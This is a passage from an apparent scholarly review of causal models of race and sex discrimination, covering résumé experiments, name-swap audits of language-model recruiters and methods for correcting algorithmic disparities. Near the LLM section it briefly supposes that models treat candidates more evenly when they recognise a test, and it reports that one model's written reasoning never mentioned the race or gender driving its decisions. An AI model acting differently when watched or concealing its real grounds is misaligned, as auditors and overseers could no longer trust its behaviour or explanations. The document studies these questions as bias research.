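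Even when the question is about one applicant, an application to the same department can convey different things to the committee depending on the applicant's sex. The committee may think a woman who applies to mathematics is unusually determined, or doubt that she belongs there, while seeing a man with the same application as ordinary.

### Whether an auditor could use a constitutive diagram

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use diagrams, but they propose diagrams of constitutive relations, which would show the practices, beliefs and patterns that make a group what it is. Researchers would use them to ask how the group's social meaning would change if one of those parts changed. They could then debate which ways of acting on those parts are wrong.

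For Berkeley, such a diagram might include women's exclusion from mathematics, the belief that mathematics suits men, and how schools advise girls. The diagram would give an auditor a reason not to treat the equal admission rates within departments as proof of fairness. The auditor might then ask why the subjects that attracted women had so few places for each applicant, and whether the university could justify that.

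However, the diagram would not produce a number. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no procedure for deciding what belongs in it, and they say that deciding which practices are unfair still requires a moral theory. Two auditors could draw different diagrams from the same records. Surveys and histories would help, but they might show only that a pattern is widespread, not that it is part of what sex is.

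An auditor could still use a causal model to record assumptions. For example, the auditor could note beside the Berkeley admissions figures that the small gaps within departments are evidence of fairness only if department choice is separate from sex.

### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept that race may be partly made up of social facts, but deny that this rules out causal models. They think the problem comes from putting race and its parts into the same diagram. They propose using two models, one with the detailed features and one with race as a summary of them.

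They explain this with the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The detailed model contains shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the simpler model contains only red and blue. A rule called an alignment connects the two models by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. A single model with both shades and colours would violate modularity, because nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade. Neither model has this problem on its own.

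The simpler model is useful only if it predicts the same effects as the detailed one, a condition called causal consistency. There are two ways to check a change from crimson to cyan:

- Change the shade in the detailed model, see that the bird stops pecking, and translate the result into the simpler model.
- Translate the change first, so that it becomes a change from red to blue, and see what the simpler model predicts.

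If the two routes always agree, the alignment is causally consistent, and it is correct to say the bird pecks because the object is red. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the routes would sometimes disagree, and "red" would have no definite effect.

For race, the detailed features might include appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood, and the alignment would assign a race to each combination of them. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of those features that the alignment assigns a different race. Race can't vary independently of these features, but this is no more of a problem than red being unable to vary independently of its shades.

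Real effects will rarely match exactly, so Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate consistency, which requires the average effect to be close to almost all the individual effects. Suppose each of three changes to a white applicant's file would make its owner most likely to be Black. The table shows how much each change lowers the chance of a loan at two banks.

| Change to the file | First bank | Second bank |
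|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 11 points | 30 points |
| Schools | 9 points | 0 points |
| Photograph | 10 points | 0 points |
| Average | 10 points | 10 points |

At the first bank, it makes sense to say that an applicant loses about 10 points for being Black. At the second, the average is the same but matches none of the changes, so the auditor should report the effect of neighbourhood instead.

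This answers the claim that constitutive relations make causal models impossible. It doesn't show that any real alignment for race is consistent, which Mossé and colleagues regard as largely an empirical question. They also assume that researchers can describe the detailed features separately from race, which is easy for a postcode but harder for, say, attending a historically Black university. If many Black families moved into a neighbourhood, living there might come to indicate something different about a person's race. Mossé and colleagues reply that an alignment can depend on such patterns, and that small experiments rarely change the patterns.

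Other defenders of causal models focus on perceived race or on signals of race, such as names. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger 2023) considers a causal analysis compatible with social constructivism. Mossé and colleagues suspect that the signal approach works only on a thin view of race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have since questioned what people perceive when they perceive race. An advantage of Mossé and colleagues' framework is that it requires neither a thick view nor a thin one. A sceptic could use the same model and label the summary "racialization" instead of race.

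### The choices that remain

Auditors who adopt this framework still have to decide which features to change along with race or sex. In *Bostock*, an employer fired a gay man because of his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what else to change.

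On one constructionist view, norms about whom men and women should love are part of gender. A model could then have separate categories for men who conform to those norms and men who don't, and changing a man's orientation would change his gender in that model. If employers treat these two groups very differently, a single category for all men would also poorly summarize how gender affects employers' decisions.

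An auditor may have good reason to hold a feature fixed even when it is part of gender. Mossé and colleagues imagine sending a man and a woman to the same job interview, both wearing skirts and makeup. This test suits an auditor who thinks that a man in a skirt deserves the same chance as a woman in one. But it doesn't show how employers treat typical men and women, so even if the employer treats these two applicants alike, the auditor would need other comparisons before concluding that the employer doesn't discriminate.

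The auditor also has to choose between two meanings of "because of her race". For example, suppose a child called Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. This could mean that her parents would have let her watch it if she had been an adult, or that they would have let her if society had different norms for children. Mossé and colleagues call the racial equivalents attribute discrimination and norm discrimination. They argue that the constitutive explanations favoured by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are best understood as explanations of the second kind, which are still causal.

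At Berkeley, the first kind concerns whether a woman would have been admitted if she had been a man in the society she lived in. The second concerns whether she would have been admitted if society had not treated mathematics as a men's subject. Admission records help with the first but contain almost no evidence about the second, because every applicant grew up under the same norms.

### Agnosticism about race as a cause

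The philosopher Alexander Tolbert recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the evidence is limited. Tolbert argues that when too many unmeasured factors could explain an apparent effect, it is reasonable not to decide whether the effect is real, and that this is always the case for claims about race.

To separate the effect of race from that of wealth, a researcher needs to compare Black and white people at each level of wealth. If no Black applicant has savings above $500,000, the researcher can't tell from the data how a bank would treat one. Such comparisons can be hardest to make where discrimination is most severe. In the slave-holding American South, for example, hardly any Black people held positions comparable to those of wealthy white people.

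The other difficulty is that racial categories can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol includes one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. "Black" similarly covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States. A change from white to Black could have different effects depending on which group someone has in mind. In Mossé and colleagues' terms, there may be no consistent alignment for race across settings.

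One objection to the first point is that wealth is an effect of race, so a researcher who wants the total effect of race shouldn't adjust for wealth. Tolbert replies that on Haslanger's account, disadvantage also helps to create races, so influence runs in both directions. That reply depends on Haslanger's account and on treating a process that takes generations as a cause of one applicant's race. It has little force for someone who holds a biological or thin constructionist view.

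Agnosticism is more convincing for broad claims, such as that race lowers income, than for a particular program. An auditor with access to a bank's model can change any input and observe the new score, even for combinations that no real applicant has. It is still uncertain which changes amount to a change of race, but the auditor can report the effect of changing a neighbourhood from South to North without settling that question.

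Researchers also disagree about how much the question matters for policy. *Race causation and underdetermination* (2022), a conference abstract, argues that someone agnostic about whether race is a cause can reinterpret and accept any policy that others would base on its causal status. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022), from the same conference, places more value on estimating such effects because an estimate can lead researchers to investigate the mechanisms that produce racial disparities. Berkeley is a similar example for sex, since a university that traced its gap to crowded departments could fund more places in them whether or not it regarded sex as the cause.

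## Experiments that change a name or other signal

A correspondence experiment tests for discrimination without modeling how race has shaped an applicant's life. Researchers write fictitious résumés, assign each one a name at random, send them to real employers and count the replies. Because the assignment is random, differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain a large gap in replies.

The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a callback rate of about 6.5 percent for Black-sounding names and a rate 3.2 percentage points higher for white-sounding ones, which makes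 the first rate about 0.67 times the second.

The later experiment with 83,000 applications, which Bommasani and colleagues compared with the pymetrics records, found a smaller gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report a gap of 2.1 points in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, while Gao and colleagues report 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

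These figures are averages over many employers. An employer may call Emily but not Lakisha by chance, so one pair of résumés is weak evidence about that employer.

### What the experiment changes

Researchers disagree about what a different name on a résumé changes, given that it doesn't change anybody's race. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that it changes the employer's perception of the applicant's race. This meets Rubin's requirement that a cause be something an experimenter could change, because changing the perception doesn't require imagining the applicant living a different life.

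Weinberger objects that Greiner and Rubin tie the effect to the moment when a decision-maker first perceives someone's race. An auditor can detect discrimination without knowing who on a hiring committee read the name, or when. Perceived race also can't replace race throughout a causal model. The hiring employer's perception of race may explain a rejection, but it can't explain qualifications the applicant lacks because of earlier discrimination.

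Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", with elements such as name, neighbourhood and dialect. Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change one stick and measure its effect. Weinberger replies that this doesn't explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan replaced Emily with Lakisha and not with another white-sounding name. The name mattered because it conveyed information about race.

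Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal. The experimenter gives a Black applicant's résumé the name the applicant would plausibly have had if they were white, and checks whether the employer responds differently. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. People created the value of authenticity, but being authentic is still different from being labeled authentic. Similarly, race can be socially constructed and still be distinct from the names and features people use to detect it.

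The signal account fits the way Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names for their study. They used birth records to find names that were more common among Black or white children, then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because respondents didn't associate them with Black people. Greiner and Rubin can explain that choice equally well, since a name that employers don't recognise as Black doesn't change the race they perceive.

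The accounts differ more when the employer is mistaken about an applicant's race. If an employer rejects a white applicant believing he is Black, Greiner and Rubin's account treats the case like any other. Weinberger's account may imply that the applicant did not suffer racial discrimination, because the signal did not match his race. Weinberger accepts that this is controversial but replies that such cases are exceptions, and that the main problem is mistreatment based on accurate perceptions. An audit based on the race the employer perceived would still count the white applicant.

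### Names that also signal class

A name can suggest an applicant's social class as well as their race. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, describes a study of the names Bria and Tamika. Birth records list roughly 80 percent of the children with each name as Black, but mothers of Brias are nearly four times as likely as mothers of Tamikas to have some college education. Close to 90 percent of survey respondents associated Tamika with being Black, but fewer than 30 percent did so for Bria. Researchers who use only widely recognised Black names may therefore choose names that also suggest a less educated family.

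Adding the name Bria to the experiment wouldn't settle whether employers care about class. Suppose employers ignore class and call back 10 percent of the applicants they think are white and 6 percent of those they think are Black.

| Name | Employers who take her to be Black | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0% | 10.0% |
| Bria | 30% | 8.8% |
| Tamika | 90% | 6.4% |

Bria does better than Tamika only because fewer employers recognise her name as Black. If the auditor knew what share of employers took each applicant to be Black, dividing each gap by that share would recover the true difference of 4 points (1.2 ÷ 0.30 for Bria and 3.6 ÷ 0.90 for Tamika). Leavitt (2026) shows in *Which Effect of Race?* that this calculation works only if, among other conditions, employers who don't take Bria to be Black learn nothing else from her name. That is doubtful if her name also suggests educated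 parents. Many researchers don't have these percentages anyway, because they measure perceived race in a separate group of people or not at all.

Researchers could instead state each applicant's education on the résumé, but that may weaken the racial signal too. In Rose's example, Emily and Latisha both graduated from Harvard with top honours in mathematics. An employer may see less racial difference between them than if it knew only their names. Rose cites an experiment in which people were more likely to classify the same face as white when the person wore a suit rather than a janitor's overalls. If the gap shrinks when both résumés list Harvard, class may have explained part of it, or the employer may have perceived a smaller difference in race.

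### Kohler-Hausmann's objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that no experiment can measure the effect of race alone. If race is a system of social meanings, employers interpret an applicant's other characteristics through it, so two applicants can't differ only in race.

Suppose a researcher wants a Black and a white applicant to have equal schooling. Both résumés could list a high-school diploma, but segregation and neglect have left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so employers may discount the Black applicant's diploma. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but that would make the Black applicant unusual. A diploma from an integrated school would make both unusual in many cities. Each design requires the researcher to know how race works in that society and to judge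 which comparison is fair.

If a researcher could remove all these differences, only physical signs such as skin colour would remain, and the employer would be assured that nothing people associate with those signs applied. An employer who still objected would be reacting to a mere physical feature, like someone who dislikes freckles. A perfectly controlled experiment would therefore remove the social meanings it was supposed to study.

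Kohler-Hausmann nevertheless accepts these experiments as evidence of discrimination. In the television sketch that gives the article its title, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up, and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for free. Viewers recognise discrimination because they know what being Black or white means in the United States and think a shopkeeper should treat both customers alike. Résumé experiments likewise persuade people because most agree that applicants with the same listed credentials deserve the same response.

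Weinberger answers with another of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Lending an ordinary person a cape would not explain why Royals have their privileges, but it would be a good test of whether passers-by treat Royals differently. This seems right, and it is consistent with Kohler-Hausmann's position. The callback gap is evidence that employers treat applicants differently, but the judgement that they should not rests on other grounds.

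The objection matters more when a study finds no gap. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a study of case files in which prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar records at similar rates. The study presents this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that perceiving someone as Black includes beliefs about class, neighbourhood and the risk of arrest, and that those beliefs affect how prosecutors read the record. They cite a finding that people are more likely to interpret the same push as violent when they think the person pushing is Black than when they think the person is white.

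Because police patrol many Black neighbourhoods heavily, a prosecutor might be more surprised to see a Black arrestee with no earlier arrests than a white one. Someone who thinks prosecutors should allow for uneven policing could therefore expect them to charge Black arrestees less often than white arrestees with the same record, and could see equal rates as unfair. Someone who thinks prosecutors should consider only the record will disagree, and measuring charging rates can't resolve that disagreement.

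### Leavitt's family of effects

Sen and Wasow study one element of race at a time, while Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea of race as an experimental treatment. Leavitt argues that both views rest on the assumption that an effect of race is causal only if everything else is held equal, and that experiments don't need this assumption. Leavitt accepts that researchers have to choose what to hold equal, but denies that this rules out causal experiments.

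In Leavitt's main example, a prosecutor reads a file that gives an arrestee's race, prior record and place of arrest. If *y* is the prosecutor's decision, the effect of race is the difference between the decisions on two files:

*y*(Black, *v*) − *y*(white, *v′*)

Here *v* and *v′* stand for the other facts in each file. They can be the same or different, which produces a family of effects:

- The all-else-equal effect compares files that differ only in race, then averages the differences using the same mix of records and places for both groups.
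- The within-race effect compares the average decision on files typical of Black arrestees with the average decision on files typical of white ones.
- A mixed effect holds some facts equal, such as the prior record, and lets others vary with race.

Suppose prosecutors charge 70 percent of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn, and 50 percent of people arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, regardless of their race or record. Brownsville accounts for 80 percent of arrests of Black people and 20 percent of arrests of white people, and the Upper East Side accounts for the rest. The all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is 12 points, because prosecutors charge 66 percent of Black arrestees and 54 percent of white ones.

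One randomised experiment can estimate all these effects. Every prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving each kind of file, because otherwise the prosecutors who read more files about Black arrestees might be harsher. The researcher then averages the decisions for each kind of file and weights the averages to match the chosen effect. Researchers usually also give Black and white arrestees the same mix of places and records, and say that this removes confounding. Leavitt shows that this step isn't needed for an unbiased estimate. If researchers take their weights from the experiment's own mix of files, as they usually do, the step only means that they estimate the all-else-equal effect rather than one of the others.

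Leavitt applied this to an experiment in which Hispanic adults in the United States rated a fictional politician, either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. Each person heard one recording of a campaign speech. Some recordings were entirely in English, and others included two sentences of Spanish in an American or a native accent. The table covers only the recordings with Spanish. Leavitt used data on candidates for the US House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish to find out what was typical.

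| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Josh Martin (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of Josué Martínez (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates with this accent | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates with this accent | 17% | 83% |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic was −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), and the within-race effect was 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15). The within-race effect compares a Hispanic candidate who usually has a native accent (average rating 0.60) with an Anglo candidate who rarely has one (average rating 0.50).

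Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates if those candidates speak as they typically do. But voters rated a native accent just as highly when it came from Josh Martin. The 0.10 is a preference for Hispanic candidates only if the accent counts as part of being Hispanic. A thin constructionist could describe the same result as a preference for native-sounding Spanish. The near-zero effect also has limits. Voters did prefer the Hispanic candidate when the speech was in English, and 35 percent of those who heard Josh Martin speak Spanish with a native accent thought he was Hispanic.

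Leavitt's framework lets researchers estimate the effect that a thick constructivist cares about, but they still have to justify their choice of what to hold equal. In studies of health care, for example, some researchers hold patients' medical needs equal and let their incomes differ, because they think needs justify different treatment and incomes don't. If an auditor studying prosecutors reported both the zero and the 12 points, readers could see how much the measured disparity depends on whether place of arrest is a legitimate reason to charge someone.

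### Name swaps in language models

Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models, the software behind chatbots, by instructing a model to act as a recruiter. They can submit the same application in two separate requests, once under each name, so the model assesses each version without access to the other.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each model, they created 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level vacancies in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in name. The researchers asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should be invited to a phone interview. A negative figure in the table means that the model's answer was "yes" more often for candidates with Black-sounding names.

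| Model | Released | Lead for white-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

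The averages also understate how much names mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. It chose the candidate with the Black-sounding name in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the one with the white-sounding name in roughly 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out in the averages. Opposite gaps cancel in the same way when an auditor pools results from several jobs.

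*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. In some realistic settings, the models favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, with differences of up to 12 percentage points in how often they recommended an interview.

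In other tests, models favored different groups. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's estimates averaged 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions, while racial differences varied from model to model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 360,000 résumés in which models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of advice with 42 kinds of prompt, in which names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes. It also cites a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons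 was significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Why the tests disagree

The results differ partly because the tests involve different decisions. A DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' test favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, while a DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' test gave men salaries that were about 2 percent higher. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same split within one study, where models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. The form of the answer can also matter, as Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating candidates and ranking them could change results about as much as changing the candidates' demographics.

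The tests also differ in what they change. Keita and colleagues gave male and female versions different pronouns and titles, and described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions typical of men raised the salary in every case. With the descriptions held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. When the instructions described a senior expert with fairness training, only one model showed a significant effect. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions rather than the name.

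Models can show a gap with realistic prompts that they don't show with simple ones. Karvonen and Marks first gave models a short hiring task and an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B, despite the same instruction. When three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

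Models might also behave differently if they recognise a test. A short prompt with a bare résumé and a warning about discrimination looks more like an experiment than an employer's request, so a model trained to appear fair might treat candidates more evenly. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this explanation, but the two researchers didn't test it, and their longer prompts also gave the models more information. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues' short prompts still produced gaps. Researchers could investigate by asking models whether each prompt looks like a test and comparing the gaps across prompts that the models rate as equally realistic.

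An employer therefore can't rely on a published name-swap result for a model it uses. It would have to repeat the test with its own prompt, vacancies and form of decision.

### Other signals of race in a résumé

A résumé can signal race even without a name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. The colleges differ in other ways, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race, which the researchers had identified from other data, greatly reduced the gap. An auditor reading the models' written explanations would not have noticed the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on a candidate's apparent race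 or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

Changing only the name on a résumé can hide a disparity if other details also signal race. Suppose a model accepts 50 percent of applicants whose résumés contain no sign that they are Black, and 40 percent of those whose résumés contain at least one. An auditor takes résumés that list a society for Black engineers and changes only the names. Because the society already signals race, the model accepts 40 percent under either name. The audit finds no gap, even though signs that an applicant is Black lower the acceptance rate.

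The auditor could change the society along with the name, or compare résumés typical of each group to estimate Leavitt's within-race effect. That would require data on which schools, jobs and memberships tend to occur together in each group. The auditor would also have to decide which of them the employer may legitimately consider, since a gap between typical résumés may partly reflect differences in relevant experience.

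A name swap can't detect disparity in software that never receives names. With the pymetrics games, for example, changing applicants' names would have produced a gap of zero, even for the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants.

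## Correcting a measured disparity

Once an audit finds a gap, whoever runs the software has to decide whether and how to close it. The five common methods differ in when they require data on people's race or gender and in their assumptions about the groups.

| Correction | Where it needs labels | What it assumes about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping or changing features | Only to check the result | Membership is separate from the features that remain |
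| Reweighting the training data | In the training data | Past records misjudge all members in the same way |
| Constraining the model in training | In the training data | Members' combined results matter, whatever makes them members |
| Setting thresholds by group | For every applicant, when the lender or employer decides | Each person belongs to one definite group |
| Searching for a model with a smaller gap | In a test sample | Members' combined results matter, whatever makes them members |

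Labels inferred from names and addresses are the least suitable for setting separate thresholds for each group, because a guess based on someone's surname could then decide whether that person gets a loan.

### Changing the features or the target

Deleting race from a model's inputs rarely closes a gap while ZIP codes and similar features remain. Deleting those too may be impractical, because race influences so much of American life that, as Pauline Kim observes in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a model that uses nothing correlated with race may be useless. Deletion can also backfire, as when a lender that stops using rent records might hurt Black applicants who always pay their rent but have had few loans. Under Lily Hu's thick constructivism, a model that uses wealth and neighbourhood still acts on race, even without race as an input.

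Changing what the software predicts can work better. If the health software that overlooked Black patients had predicted illness instead of cost, it would have helped anyone whose past costs understated their needs, without the hospital having to know a patient's race.

### Reweighting and constraints

Suppose a company trains hiring software on managers' ratings of 200 men and 100 women. The managers rated 120 men and 30 women as good, so half of all the employees got a good rating. A method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders gives each employee's record a weight. The weight is the number of employees of that sex who would have that rating if ratings were unrelated to sex, divided by the number who actually have it.

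| | Actual number | Number if unrelated to sex | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men rated good | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| Men rated poor | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| Women rated good | 30 | 50 | 1.67 |
| Women rated poor | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |

During training, a woman rated good now counts twice as much as a man rated good. This correction is sensible if managers underrated women by about that much. But if the women really performed worse, perhaps because the company had trained them less, the software will learn to overestimate women's performance and underestimate men's. The weights also don't guarantee equal selection rates, since the software can still favour features that are more common among men.

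A constraint acts on the gap directly. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error *E*. Constrained training looks for the lowest value of

*E* + λ × |*r*₁ − *r*₂|

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two groups' selection rates and λ is the penalty for a gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.30, and another has an error of 0.22 and a gap of 0.10. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 0.215 and 0.225, so the more accurate model wins. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.26 and 0.24, so the more equal one wins. By choosing λ, the developer decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

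The finished model usually doesn't receive an applicant's sex, so it can only select more women by rewarding features that women are more likely to have. Zachary Lipton and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this can help the wrong people. If more women than men have worked part-time, the model may reward part-time work, which helps men who have worked part-time and may hurt women who have always worked full-time.

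### Different thresholds for different groups

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for loans, and software estimates each person's chance of repaying. The estimates are right on average in both groups.

| Chance of repaying | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 500 |
| 80% | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 200 | 200 |
| 60% | 500 | 100 |

Suppose a lender has money for 1,000 loans. It can approve everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, or it can equalise approval rates by setting the threshold at 70 percent for Black applicants and 90 percent for white applicants.

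| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 300 | 500 |
| White applicants approved | 700 | 500 |
| Expected defaults by Black borrowers | 50 | 110 |
| Expected defaults by white borrowers | 90 | 50 |

With separate thresholds, 200 Black applicants who have a 70 percent chance of repaying get loans, and 200 white applicants who have an 80 percent chance lose theirs. About 60 of the new borrowers will default and may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. The 500 Black applicants with the lowest scores get nothing from the change. The lender can expect 20 more defaults in total.

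White applicants lose loans only because the number of loans is fixed. If the lender could fund 200 more, it could lower the threshold for Black applicants and keep the threshold for white applicants at 80 percent. The approval rates would then be 50 percent for Black applicants and 70 percent for white applicants, and the lender would bear the cost.

This method depends on labels more than any of the others. Suppose an applicant has one Black parent, one white parent and a 70 percent chance of repaying. The lender approves the loan if it records the applicant as Black and refuses it if it records the applicant as white. The applicant would have good reason to ask who chose the label and what it describes.

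Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, defend separate thresholds in some cases. They hold that using software is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, so equal error rates are not the right goal. They draw on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that wrongly jailing a Black person does more damage to others than wrongly jailing a white person, because it adds to the harm heavy policing has already done to Black communities. On this argument, a court should require a higher risk score before it detains a Black suspect for some crimes. The argument treats race as a position in a hierarchy, so it would no longer apply if the hierarchy disappeared. It also relies on an estimate of harm to whole communities, which is much harder to check than an error rate.

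### Searching for an equally accurate model

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but classify some people differently, especially those near the cut-off. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for a job, and two models each classify 800 of the 1,000 correctly. Under the first model, 200 Black and 300 white applicants pass, so the Black pass rate is 0.67 times the white rate. Under the second, 230 and 280 pass, and the ratio is 0.82. An employer that chooses the second model narrows the gap without losing accuracy.

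The search needs race labels for a sample of people, but the chosen model can then treat every applicant without regard to race. Some applicants still lose, since the second model passes 20 fewer white people. The developer should also test the chosen model on new data, because the smallest gap among a hundred models is partly due to luck. There may also be no suitable model, particularly if the groups differ greatly in the outcome the software predicts.

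### Whether using race to correct a model is disparate treatment

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the US executive branch, set out a broad argument against such corrections in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concerns hiring practices in general. Applied to software, its reasoning is:

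1. Treating people worse because of their race is disparate treatment.
2. Even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.
3. A company that adjusts software to narrow a racial gap has that purpose.
4. The company therefore discriminates against the group whose share falls.

The OLC's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that white candidates had done better than others, and threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

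Kim replies that US law has never banned all awareness of race. Employers may, for instance, collect data on race and try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Kim also distinguishes removing an arbitrary obstacle from preferring one group's members over another's, and argues that no "correct" model exists before a developer thinks about fairness. Developers choose the data, the target and the method, and different choices produce equally good models, so a white applicant who is rejected by one of them hasn't necessarily lost anything they were entitled to. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably illegal and that the legality of others is unclear.

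The point about entitlement isn't enough by itself. If an employer chose between two equally accurate models and took one because it passed fewer Black applicants, almost everyone would call that discrimination, even though nobody was entitled to the other model. Kim's case therefore rests more on the difference between removing an unfair obstacle and creating one. That difference will persuade people who think a racial gap is usually a sign of an unfair obstacle, but not those who think the law should treat every racial purpose alike.

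*Ricci* itself gives Kim some support. The Court objected to discarding exam results after people had studied for and taken the test, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A model search before launch looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. Separate thresholds are much harder to defend, because in 1991 Congress prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex.

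Constitutional rules are less strict for sex than for race, and they sometimes let a government treat women and men differently. Deborah Hellman's *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes that courts ask why sex predicts a trait, and presumptively forbid its use if past injustice is the likely reason. Under that test, a state could not use sex to give women lower scores if women earned less because of pay discrimination. It might be able to use a separate risk scale for women defendants if injustice doesn't explain why they reoffend less often than men.

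### The case for and against disparate impact liability

Disparate impact liability, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), has given companies a legal reason to look for corrections. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the work, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers.

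Supporters of the doctrine say that intent is too hard to prove. In *Griggs*, for example, the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect, yet the trial court found no discriminatory intent. Software makes intent even harder to prove, since a model has no intentions and its developers may not know which patterns it uses. Supporters also see no reason to let an employer keep a useless requirement that shuts out one group, even if nobody meant any harm.

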